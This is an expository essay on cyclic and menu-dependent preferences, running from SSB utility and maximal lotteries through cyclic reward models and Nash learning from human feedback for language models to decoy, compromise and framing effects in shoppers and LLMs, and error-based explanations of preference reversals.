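Two separate draws can come out in nine ways. X pays more than Y in five of them, Y pays more than Z in five, and Z pays more than X in five. The gambler prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although each bet pays 5 on average.

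### The axioms

Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, restates Fishburn's representation theorem. An agent's preferences fit the SSB formula exactly when they satisfy three axioms:

- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Convexity: if the agent prefers p to q and likes p at least as much as r, it prefers p to any mixture of q and r that includes some q. The same holds with the preferences reversed. If it is indifferent between p and each of the other two, it is indifferent between p and any mixture of them.
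- Symmetry: suppose the agent prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and finds q exactly as good as a coin flip between p and r. If mixing p and r in some proportion gives something as good as a coin flip between p and q, then swapping p and r in that mixture gives something as good as a coin flip between r and q, and vice versa.

Symmetry is the least intuitive of the three. Fishburn justified it by saying that p should be better than q by exactly as much as q is worse than p. Brandl and Brandt quote him as unsure whether this is a convention or a testable hypothesis.

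The theory drops transitivity and independence, though convexity preserves part of independence. To see how independence fails, mix p and q each with the same lottery r, keeping a share λ of the original. The first mixture's score against the second is

λ² · φ(p, q) + λ(1 − λ) · [φ(p, r) + φ(r, q)]

In expected utility theory the bracket equals φ(p, q), so the total is λ · φ(p, q) and the preference never changes. In SSB utility the bracket can have the opposite sign from φ(p, q) and outweigh the first term, so the theory allows Allais's switch when each option's outcome is drawn from its own hat.

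Restoring transitivity gives weighted linear utility, which the economist Soo Hong Chew proposed in 1983. Each lottery then has its own score again, a ratio of two averages. One example is E[eᵘ] / E[e⁻ᵘ], which Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan derived for one kind of regret. Restoring independence as well gives expected utility. Nakamura also proved that if preferences satisfying continuity and convexity contain any cycle, they contain one with only three lotteries.

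### A mixture that nothing beats

The theory needs one adjustment to apply to A, B and C, because the three acts are the same lottery and the formula for independent lotteries gives zero for every comparison between them. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, compare acts state by state instead, as regret theory does. Their model allows an act to yield a lottery in a state, so it also covers drawing lots among A, B and C.

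Now imagine a game in which two players each name an act without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins φ(own act, other act) from the second, so one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers zero-sum games of this kind. If the number of options is finite, each player has a random strategy that guarantees a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the two players are in identical positions and the value must be zero. The strategy is therefore a mixture p for which

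φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every option or mixture q

A maximal lottery is a random mixture of options that the agent likes at least as much as any other option or mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, it means playing each move with probability one third.

For the gambler who squares his gaps, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C one third each. The table also includes a worse version of A that pays 2 less in every state, or 8, 18 and 28. Each score for a single act is a sum over the three equally likely states:

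| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against A minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +200 | −200 | +12 |
| B | −200 | 0 | +200 | −36 |
| C | +200 | −200 | 0 | +356 |
| One third of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | +111 |

The mixture ties with each of A, B and C. It scores (12 − 36 + 356)/3, or about 111, against A minus 2, so adding that option doesn't change the best choice, even though the gambler prefers A minus 2 to B. Any other mixture of A, B and C loses to one of them. For instance, he prefers A to any mixture that gives B a higher probability than C.

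The mixture is a best choice only in the sense that the gambler prefers no other option to it. He is indifferent between it and A, and between it and B, yet he prefers A to B, so his indifference isn't transitive either.

Still, an agent that chooses this way passes two common tests of consistent choice. If it chooses an option from a large menu, it also chooses that option from any smaller menu that contains it. If it chooses an option from each of two menus, it also chooses that option from the combined menu. Brandl and Brandt prove that a continuous choice rule passes both tests exactly when it picks the unbeaten options of some continuous and convex preference, which may be cyclic. They conclude there is little justification for demanding transitivity. But their result requires every menu to include all mixtures of its options, and someone can offer the gambler a swap of A for C without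 also offering mixtures of the two.

### After the draw

Suppose the gambler draws lots and gets A. He now prefers C to A, by the same 200 as before. Brandl and Brandt argue that an agent with its best mixture "would not be tempted to exchange it" for any later offer. That is true while he holds the undrawn ticket, but the draw replaces the ticket with A. After the draw, whether anyone can exploit him depends on how he handles a series of offers.

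The problem doesn't arise when the mixture can itself be adopted, without a draw. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates vote on four ways to divide a national budget. Majorities prefer the first proposal to the second by 40 votes, the second to the third by 10, and the third to the first by 10. The maximal lottery gives the first two proposals a weight of 1/6 each, the third 2/3, and the fourth nothing. Each of the first three weights is proportional to the margin between the other two proposals. The delegates can adopt this mixture as a budget, with 30% for health and 25% for education. This requires an assumption that Brandl and Brandt acknowledge is restrictive, since it doesn't allow for diminishing returns to spending on a department.

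A language model usually does make a draw, because it generates one answer at a time from a probability distribution over possible answers.

### Reward models that allow cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human preferences. Developers usually ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score r, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between the answers' scores, so it rules out cycles, as expected utility does.

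Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the difference with a skew-symmetric score. Their general preference model turns each answer into a list of numbers, which it treats as pairs of coordinates. In the simplest case there is one pair, so each answer is a point (a, b) in the plane, and its score against an answer at (c, d) is

s = a · d − b · c

If every answer has the same second coordinate, s is proportional to the difference between the first coordinates, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each scores 0.87 against the next, which corresponds to a 70% chance of being preferred, so the preferences form a cycle. With enough pairs of coordinates, the model can represent any skew-symmetric table of scores.

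Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four datasets built to contain cycles. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. No single reward can match all of these preferences, because any ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

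Language models trained with these scores improved less clearly. In the third round of training with the paper's own method and the larger preference model, an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's 41.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for Bradley–Terry training. But the answers were also much longer, averaging 3,249 tokens compared with 1,969. After a correction for length, Bradley–Terry training scored higher, at 40.4% compared with 39.0%.

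*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026), which cites Fishburn's theory, reports a larger improvement from the same kind of model. Its method puts the scores from different pairs of coordinates on a common scale before combining them, so that a language model can't do well by improving on just one quality, such as length. The language model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for one trained similarly with a single reward, and it gave shorter answers.

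Most of this gain probably comes from scoring several qualities separately rather than from representing cycles. One pair of coordinates is already enough to represent a cycle, yet the win rate rose from 44.2% with one pair to 56.5% with three.

### Training toward the unbeaten mixture

When preferences form a cycle, there is no highest-scoring answer to train toward. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, trains toward a maximal lottery instead. Developers first fit a model of the probability that people prefer one answer to another. They then train a language model to win as often as possible against its strongest opponent:

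maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here π and π′ are language models, and P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to an answer from π′. In practice the opponent often comes from earlier versions of the same model. According to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the original method won 59.8% of text summarization comparisons against an RLHF-trained model.

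Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that the solution to this problem is a maximal lottery, provided that people with no preference between two answers pick one at random. They also trained small language models to name a favourite colour, using made-up preferences. In one test, three imaginary people had these rankings:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
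|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | green | blue |
| Second | blue | red | green |
| Third | green | blue | red |

Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The model trained toward the maximal lottery produced each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model always produced green, though nothing in the preferences favours green.

The methods also differed when there was no cycle. With three people ranking the colours blue, red, green and two ranking them red, green, blue, a majority puts blue first. The maximal-lottery model chose blue, but the RLHF model chose red. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward effectively counts how often each colour wins across all comparisons, and red wins 7 to blue's 6 because everyone prefers red to green. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue.

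*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes another advantage, in people's average welfare. In its model, each person has utilities for the answers and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, and η measures how closely the choices follow the utilities. When η is large, the best answer gives people, in the worst case, about η/2 times the average welfare that the maximal lottery does. No method that sees only one comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. For standard reward learning without a penalty for changing the model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

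Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which pulls the result away from the exact maximal lottery. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as this penalty weakens, the losses of the standard iterative method can grow exponentially because it explores too few answers. The paper's alternative method avoids this growth. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that one algorithm can reach a maximal lottery without the penalty, if some maximal lottery gives every answer a positive probability.

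Maximal lotteries can also be very sensitive to who votes. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, use them to compare AI models. In one example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Every preference in both groups has the same margin. If English speakers make up 51% of users, the maximal lottery picks model 1 every time. If they make up 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each. To guard against this, Khalaf and colleagues choose the mixture of models whose worst result in any group is as good as possible.

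### Whose preferences are cyclic

Ana, Bob and Carla each have transitive preferences. The cycle appears only when someone combines their preferences by majority vote, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Cycles in pooled data are therefore not evidence that any individual has cyclic preferences. Baillon and colleagues found few cycles in individual choices.

It is also uncertain how common the pooled cycles are. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that with at least three people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. For this second result, they assume that people's rankings are random draws from a particular statistical model, and real people may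 agree more than this implies. When Khalaf and colleagues applied maximal lotteries to votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing AI models, the lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cycle among the top models would have spread the weight. The perfect score that Zhang and colleagues report doesn't show how common cycles are, because they constructed their cycles by linking ratings of different qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness.

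A language model trained on cyclic preferences doesn't necessarily have them. If it names each of the three colours a third of the time, it behaves like an agent that is indifferent among them. Finding a cycle would require offering it the colours two at a time. Training might well produce a cycle, because the maximal lottery over two colours is the majority's choice. A model that learned to make the majority's choice for each pair would choose red over blue, blue over green, and green over red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used the same three-colour prompt throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether that happens.

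## Preferences that depend on the menu or the frame

The RLHF model that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained chose red from red, blue and green, but chose blue after they removed green. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between two options not depend on which other options are available. Shoppers violate it too, even when no lottery or vote is involved, and rewording the same menu can also change what they choose.

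### The third toaster

*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) describes an experiment in which most subjects chose a good toaster for $20 over a somewhat better one for $30. When the menu also included a marginally better toaster for $50, they switched to the $30 one. This is the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option moves people toward the option that is now in the middle.

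In the attraction effect, or decoy effect, the added option is clearly worse than one of the others. If the third toaster costs $38 and is no better than the $30 one, nobody has a reason to buy it, but its presence makes people more likely to choose the $30 toaster over the $20 one.

Both effects violate independence of irrelevant alternatives but need not violate transitivity. A shopper may rank the toasters consistently when she sees two at a time and depart from that ranking only when she sees all three. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe only preferences between two options, on the assumption that the same preferences settle choices from larger menus.

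Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, list several experiments that reproduced the attraction effect with real stakes. They are less convinced that the effect matters much outside the laboratory, and cite doubts raised in other studies about its practical importance.

### Weights that the menu sets

Many models of these effects share one formula. An option has several attributes, such as quality and price, and its value on a menu M is

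V(x | M) = Σ w_k(M) · u_k(x)

where u_k(x) is what attribute k of the option is worth to the shopper and w_k(M) is the weight she gives that attribute. With constant weights this is an ordinary utility function. The models differ in how the menu changes the weights.

Suppose the basic toaster's quality is worth $30 to her and the better one's is worth $40. The basic one costs $20 and the better one $30, so she gains $10 from either, and if she weights quality and price equally, she is indifferent between them. The decoy's quality is also worth $40, but it costs $38.

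Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed in 1993 that people compare each option with the others on the menu and give its disadvantages more weight than its advantages. If a luxury toaster worth $50 and priced at $40 replaces the decoy, all three toasters are equally good deals. The middle toaster is worse than each of the others by 10 on one attribute, for a total disadvantage of 20. Each extreme is worse than the middle by 10 and worse than the opposite extreme by 20, for a total of 30. Each toaster's advantages add up to the same total as its disadvantages, so if disadvantages count double, the middle toaster scores −20 and the extremes −30. This explains the compromise effect. Bordalo and colleagues object that the model predicts compromise too often, because people choose extreme options in many situations.

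Their own model carries salience theory over from lotteries to products. An attribute stands out for a product when it is far from the menu's average for that attribute, in proportion to its size:

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

Whichever attribute stands out more gets the weight 2/(1 + δ), and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.7 the weights are 1.18 and 0.82. With two toasters on the menu, the average quality is 35 and the average price 25. For the better toaster, quality has a salience of 0.07 and price 0.09, so she notices mainly that it is expensive. The decoy raises the average price to $29.33, almost what the better toaster costs. Now its quality stands out instead:

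| Toaster | Quality | Price | Value with two on the menu | Value with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Better | 40 | 30 | −2.4 | 22.4 |
| Decoy | 40 | 38 | | −11.8 |

The buyer chooses the basic toaster from the menu of two and the better one from the menu of three. If the decoy's quality is worth $41, the decoy is no longer dominated, but she still switches to the better toaster, which is now a compromise between the other two.

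The model fits the experiment's $50 toaster less well. Bordalo and colleagues' theorem requires the middle product to stay more expensive than average, so the third toaster must cost less than $40 here. At $50, it makes the $30 toaster cheaper than average, price stands out again, and with these qualities the shopper stays with the basic one. If the first two toasters are equally good deals, a marginally better third one at $50 makes the shopper switch only if the basic toaster is worth between $20 and about $23.

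The model does better at predicting that a decoy can make an expensive product look like a bargain but rarely does the same for a cheap one. Heath and Chatterjee's 1995 survey of decoy experiments found this asymmetry, which a general preference for middle options can't explain.

### Does a wider range raise or lower the weight?

Two other models weight each attribute using only its range, which is the gap between its best and worst values on the menu. In Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's 2013 focusing model, a wider range attracts attention, so the attribute's weight rises. In Bushong and colleagues' relative thinking model, a wider range makes any fixed difference look smaller, so the weight falls. Bushong and colleagues also assume that the weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so a large difference still counts for more than a small one when each spans its whole range.

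With only the basic and better toasters on the menu, both ranges are 10 and the shopper is indifferent in both models. The decoy widens the price range to 18 and leaves the quality range alone. If the weight is √Δ for focusing and 1/√Δ for relative thinking, where Δ is the range, the comparison between the original two toasters becomes:

| | Focusing | Relative thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality (range 10) | 3.16 | 0.316 |
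| Weight on price (range 18) | 4.24 | 0.236 |
| Better toaster's advantage in quality | 31.6 | 3.16 |
| Better toaster's disadvantage in price | 42.4 | 2.36 |
| Choice | basic | better |

Relative thinking thus produces the attraction effect, and focusing produces its opposite. But under relative thinking the effect is equally strong in both directions, which doesn't fit the asymmetry in Heath and Chatterjee's survey. A $20 toaster with quality worth only $22 would widen the quality range to $18 and push the shopper toward the basic model just as strongly.

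Neither model predicts a preference for the middle toaster when all three are equally good deals, because the luxury toaster widens both ranges equally. The compromise effect seems to need a richer comparison than these models make. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an option's utility into its own value, a term for each other option on the menu, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. A single other option can produce a decoy effect, but a compromise effect, by their definition, requires a positive term for a pair, because the option gains from having an extreme on each side. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) prove that one of their rules, which averages an option's ranks across attributes, weighted by attention, can produce the attraction effect but never the compromise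 effect.

Experiments have supported both focusing and relative thinking. Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had spent 30 minutes in a shop and were about to buy a phone for $500. Some had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes. Others had expected a price between $190 and $810 and a visit of 15 to 45 minutes. The first group, which had expected a narrower range of prices and a wider range of times, was more willing to fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5, as relative thinking predicts.

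Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested a suggestion by Bushong and colleagues that focusing, which means giving more weight to attributes with a wider range, dominates when there are many attributes. They had 1,603 people rank four work contracts. Two were the same for everyone, 9 tasks for a wage of 2.20 and 12 tasks for 2.70, and the other two widened the range of either wages or tasks. When wages and tasks were the only attributes, the range made no detectable difference. When the contracts also included two more kinds of task, people gave more weight to the attribute with the wider range, and the effect was large. Under time pressure, people focused even with two attributes.

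The null result with two attributes counts somewhat against relative thinking, since the design closely followed one that had supported it. But Bondi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Somerville in which the average participant would pay about 17% more for a product after an apparently irrelevant option was added to the menu. A model in which an attribute's weight always rises with its range, or always falls, can't fit all of these results. Bondi and colleagues see both effects as responses to limited mental resources, which suggests that an agent with more capacity should show both less.

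### Cycles without a third option

Menu-dependent weights can break transitivity as well, because a pair of options is itself a menu. Bushong and colleagues note this in passing, and their example is easy to sharpen. A laptop seller offers a customer one of three extras:

- a slightly better screen and a slightly better battery, each worth $20 to him
- a much better screen, worth $50
- $60 in cash

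With the weight 1/√Δ, an advantage that spans the whole range of its attribute counts as the square root of its size. The cash therefore beats the $50 screen, by 7.7 (√60) to 7.1 (√50). The $50 screen beats the double upgrade by 5.5 to 4.5, because it is ahead by 30 on the screen and behind by 20 on the battery. But the double upgrade beats the cash by 8.9 to 7.7, because its two advantages count separately. His preferences form a cycle, since he prefers the double upgrade, worth $40, over $60 in cash, the cash over the $50 screen, and the $50 screen over the double upgrade.

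Bushong and colleagues lean toward calling this a mistake, since they assume that the weights can affect what people choose without affecting how much they enjoy it. Some departures from independence of irrelevant alternatives are easier to defend. For example, a shopper who doesn't know what a good toaster is worth can treat a third toaster on the menu as evidence about the other two. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) models people who are unsure of their own values but can tell whether an option is better or worse than a reference point on each attribute. These people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and their choices show decoy and range effects as a result.

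Bushong and colleagues accept that people learn from the menu but doubt that this explains all range effects. The effects also appear when the menu gives people little information about the attributes, as in choices between simple lotteries, where the attributes are a probability and a sum of money, and in choices involving percentage scores, which everyone knows run from 0 to 100.

### Choosing in stages

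An agent's choices can also depend on the menu even if it never weighs attributes against each other. Manzini and Mariotti's *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007) describes agents that apply two criteria in a fixed order. The first narrows the menu to a shortlist, and the second picks from it.

In their example, an arbitrator must choose among three ways of dividing something, x, y and z. Division z is better than x for someone and worse for nobody, so the arbitrator rules out x whenever z is possible. The other two pairs can't be settled this way, so the arbitrator ranks them by fairness, x above y and y above z.

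| On offer | Removed from the shortlist | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | nothing | x |
| y and z | nothing | y |
| x and z | x | z |
| x, y and z | x | y |

The arbitrator chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, so the pairwise choices form a cycle. When all three are available, the arbitrator can still decide, and chooses y. Removing z then changes the choice from y to x, even though z was not the option chosen. Manzini and Mariotti call this an entirely reasonable way to reach a decision. But whoever controls the menu has some control over the result.

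An ordinary maximizer satisfies what economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference: if it chooses x from a menu that contains y, it never chooses y from a menu that contains x. The arbitrator breaks this axiom. Manzini and Mariotti prove that an agent's choices fit the two-stage procedure exactly when they satisfy two weaker conditions:

- Weak WARP: if the agent chooses x over y when only those two are available, and also chooses x from a larger menu that contains y, then it doesn't choose y from any menu in between that contains x.
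- Expansion, which agents that choose by maximal lottery also satisfy: an option that wins on each of two menus also wins on the combined menu.

Suppose a diner chooses steak when the menu has only steak and fish, and chooses it again when the menu also has a long list of pizzas. Under Weak WARP, she can't then choose fish when the menu has steak, fish and only some of those pizzas. Adding dishes may give her a reason to reject the steak, but if the full list of pizzas doesn't, part of that list doesn't either.

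The proof recovers the two criteria from the agent's choices. In the first stage, option x eliminates option y if the agent never chooses y from any menu that contains x. The second criterion is given by the agent's choices between pairs of options. When both conditions hold, these two criteria reproduce every choice.

Expansion requires that an agent who chooses an option over each rival separately also choose it when all the rivals are present. If neither criterion removes the option in any pair, neither can remove it from the full menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2005) point out in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, an earlier version of the paper, that this holds however many criteria the agent applies in turn.

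The shopper in salience theory chooses the basic toaster over the better one, and also over the decoy, but takes the better one when she sees all three. No list of criteria applied in a fixed order can produce these choices. A shopper who works by shortlist can show the attraction effect only if she would choose the decoy over the basic toaster when those were the only two. An experimenter can therefore tell the two kinds of model apart by offering shoppers just the decoy and the basic toaster.

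Manzini and Mariotti motivate their model with high rates of cyclic choice in experiments. Much of that cycling may be noise, so the model's best support is that its procedure resembles how many people say they hire staff or pick investments. They also cite an experiment with gray jays. All the birds preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the one raisin to the three.

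### Choosing within a frame

Sometimes the menu stays the same and only the presentation changes. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the menu and f is the frame. A frame is any observable feature that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. It could be the order of names on a ballot, the option a website selects by default, or the number of advertisements for each product.

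Suppose an observer sees what an agent chooses but not the frame. For each menu, the observer can only list the options that the agent chooses in at least one frame. Salant and Rubinstein ask when these lists look like the work of a single ordering. They consider agents for whom each frame brings its own complete ranking to mind, from which the agent takes the top option. For such agents they prove two results:

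- The lists fit a transitive but possibly incomplete ordering if an option that the agent sometimes chooses from A and sometimes chooses from B is also one that it chooses, in some frame, from A and B combined.
- The lists fit a complete and transitive ordering if something stronger holds. Whenever the agent sometimes chooses x from a menu that contains y, and sometimes chooses y from another menu, it also chooses x, in some frame, from the two menus combined.

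Conversely, any lists that come from such an ordering can come from an agent of the corresponding kind. x ranks strictly above y in the ordering when the agent chooses x over y in every frame.

Suppose a customer values three phone plans at 1, 2 and 3, and adds 1.5 to whichever is the default. When the middle plan is the default, it beats the best plan by 3.5 to 3. When the worst plan is the default, it beats the middle plan by 2.5 to 2. But the worst plan never beats the best, because even as the default it is worth only 2.5. These choices fit a transitive ordering in which the best plan ranks above the worst and the middle plan has no fixed rank against either. They don't fit a complete ordering, since the customer never chooses the worst plan from all three.

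A person who takes the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood fails even the weaker condition. Given three options, he sometimes chooses the middle one when it is paired with either of the others, but never when all three are available. No single transitive ordering describes his choices across moods, although he is consistent within each mood.

Even when a single ordering fits an agent's choices, it may not reflect what she wants. If someone goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, her choices fit a complete ordering with just two levels, good enough and not good enough. The options on the upper level look tied, although she may like some of them much better than others. If enough advertising can sell a consumer anything, every option ties with every other, and the ordering contains no information. These agents are consistent in the weak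 sense that a formula fits their choices.

The framework also depends on a judgment about what is irrelevant to the choice. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who chooses a different husband for each woman. The woman could formally be the frame, but she is relevant to the choice.

### Language models under different frames

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 language models to vote for A or B, using two wordings of the same choice. In both, A is the safe choice, and those who choose B die unless enough others choose B. In the first wording, the models are told outright that anyone who chooses A will survive. In the second, they are told that if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording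 and 68.8% with the second.

Wang and Zhang treat the wordings as logically equivalent, which is nearly true except in an exact tie. But the second wording states that a majority for B saves everyone and leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe. Some of the difference may come from models that didn't make that inference. The size of the effect varied from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to 100 for Mistral's.

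*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests a theory of why frames matter that Shleifer had published the same year with Bordalo, Gennaioli and Lanzani. In this theory, a person first decides what kind of problem she faces by recalling similar ones. For example, jam reminds her of treats in an organic farm shop but of staples in a convenience store. This categorization then determines how she weighs quality and price. If she sees the jam as a treat, she gives more weight to quality and less to price.

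The experiment covered 12 models and 140,000 trials. Each question offered a standard and a premium version of one of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. A neutral sentence preceded each question, with or without a cue. Some cues suggested pleasure (for example, the buyer had just earned a small reward) and others practicality (for example, this was an ordinary purchase). To measure the weights, Sun and colleagues also varied the premium version's price and quality in small steps and recorded how strongly each model's preference responded.

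Every model chose the premium version more often after a cue for pleasure than after a practical cue, on average more than twice as often. The difference was largest when the purchase was described as a treat (248% more premium choices) and smallest when it was paid for with a gift card (36% more). Without a cue, the models chose much more as they did after a cue for pleasure, so most of the difference came from the practical cues reducing premium choices.

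The weights, which could be measured in the ten models with detailed enough output, did not follow the theory. In only 26% of the combinations of model and cue did a cue for pleasure make the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as in people. In 62% only one of the changes was in the human direction, and in 12% both were in the opposite direction. Counting the two attributes separately, 57% of the changes were in the human direction, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

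Other results fit the idea that the models sort problems into categories. When a question without a cue followed eight example purchases, changing all eight from practical to pleasurable raised premium choices from 49% to 74%. Cues had the most effect on products that are neither clearly treats nor clearly staples. Within each kind of cue, the models responded sensibly, choosing the premium version less often as its price rose and more often as its quality improved. This is close to Salant and Rubinstein's assumption that each frame triggers its own ranking.

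Sun and colleagues found that neither larger model size nor reasoning before answering reliably reduced context effects. Both should reduce them if the effects come from limited capacity. The two largest Qwen 3 models responded less to the cues than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model responded about three times as strongly as the smallest. Step-by-step reasoning did not weaken the effect in any of the four Qwen models and significantly strengthened it in two.

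Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about rationality. Sun and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the human pattern comes from theory and earlier studies. A cue may also be information. A buyer who mentions a small reward and a treat has told the model something about what she wants, and a good assistant should take it into account. Sun and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the most advanced models in their sample were the most sensitive to context. A cue of that kind wouldn't be a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense.

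### Irrelevant options in a decision model

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied how changing the menu affects Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Companies use such models to sort messages, for example by what a bank customer wants. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, applied to probabilities, means that adding a third option to the list does not change the ratio between the first two options' probabilities.

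Rajput and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and made 299,463 calls to the model. They compared the right answer with the most tempting wrong one, then added a third option. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two by more than the model's random variation. The typical change in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, where a change of 0.3 turns a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, had this effect. The changes grew as the list got longer and reached about 1 at 255 options.

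Adding an option that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from the wrong answer, which helped the right one. Rajput and colleagues count this as evidence against the attraction effect, which would have made the wrong answer more popular. However, their added options were similar to the wrong answer but not clearly worse, so their test differs from the toaster test.

Some of these departures are sensible. When the added option paraphrased the wrong answer, a fixed ratio would have required the right answer's probability to fall from 66% to about 49%, just because the wrong answer was listed twice. It fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took its share almost entirely from the original wording, though it received about a third of their combined probability instead of half.

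The model can also satisfy the condition almost perfectly, since adding options barely changed the ratios when Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option. But picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than using the joint list. With 128 options, the separate questions gave the right answer 69% of the time and the joint list 85%.

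## Stable preferences behind noisy or mixed choices

Someone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other, or who switches toasters when a decoy appears, may still have ordinary, stable preferences. The inconsistency may come from how those preferences turn into answers. People make errors, and they may treat other options on the menu as evidence about value. They may also use different rankings at different times, each consistent on its own.

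### Reversals from unequal errors

Suppose everyone slightly prefers the $-bet to the P-bet, but 40% of people choose the P-bet by mistake and only 10% price it higher by mistake. If the errors in the two tasks are independent, 36% of people (0.4 × 0.9) choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher, while 6% (0.6 × 0.1) do the opposite. Most of the reversals go in the same direction, as in the classic experiments, even though nobody's preference has changed.

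O'Donoghue and colleagues work out how far this explanation can go. In their model, each person has a sure sum that they find exactly as good as a bet, and adds a random error to it whenever they choose or state a value. Say the bet is worth $12 to someone whose errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of $4 in choosing and $2 in valuing:

| Sure sum on offer | Chance of choosing the sum | Chance of valuing the bet below the sum |
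|---|---|---|
| $10 | 31% | 16% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% |
| $14 | 69% | 84% |

At $10 this person looks more cautious when choosing, and at $14 more cautious when valuing, because the larger errors in choosing pull the choice percentage closer to 50%. The two percentages match only if the sum on offer equals the bet's true worth. Experimenters have usually tested for stable preferences by checking whether the two percentages are equal, but this also tests whether the errors are equal, and there is little reason to expect that they are.

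Stable preferences still constrain behavior if errors are symmetric, meaning that they are as likely to be too high as too low. A person who is more likely than not to choose the sure sum must then also be more likely than not to value the bet below it. Similarly, if most members of a group choose the sure sum, most must also value the bet below it, provided that their preferences are symmetric around the group's average and unrelated to their errors. With symmetric errors alone, the share of a group that chooses the sure sum can differ from the share that values the bet below it by as much as 50 percentage points.

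O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the majority test to 323 earlier experiments, nearly all of them on preference reversals, and 424 newer ones:

| | Earlier experiments | Newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option more popular in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| Majorities on opposite sides | 45% | 23% |
| Majorities on opposite sides by more than chance allows | 20% | 12% |

Statistically, 80% to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the test accepts half of all possible pairs of shares. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the choices split about evenly, while 88% of the prices favoured the $-bet. That pair is on the edge of what the test accepts.

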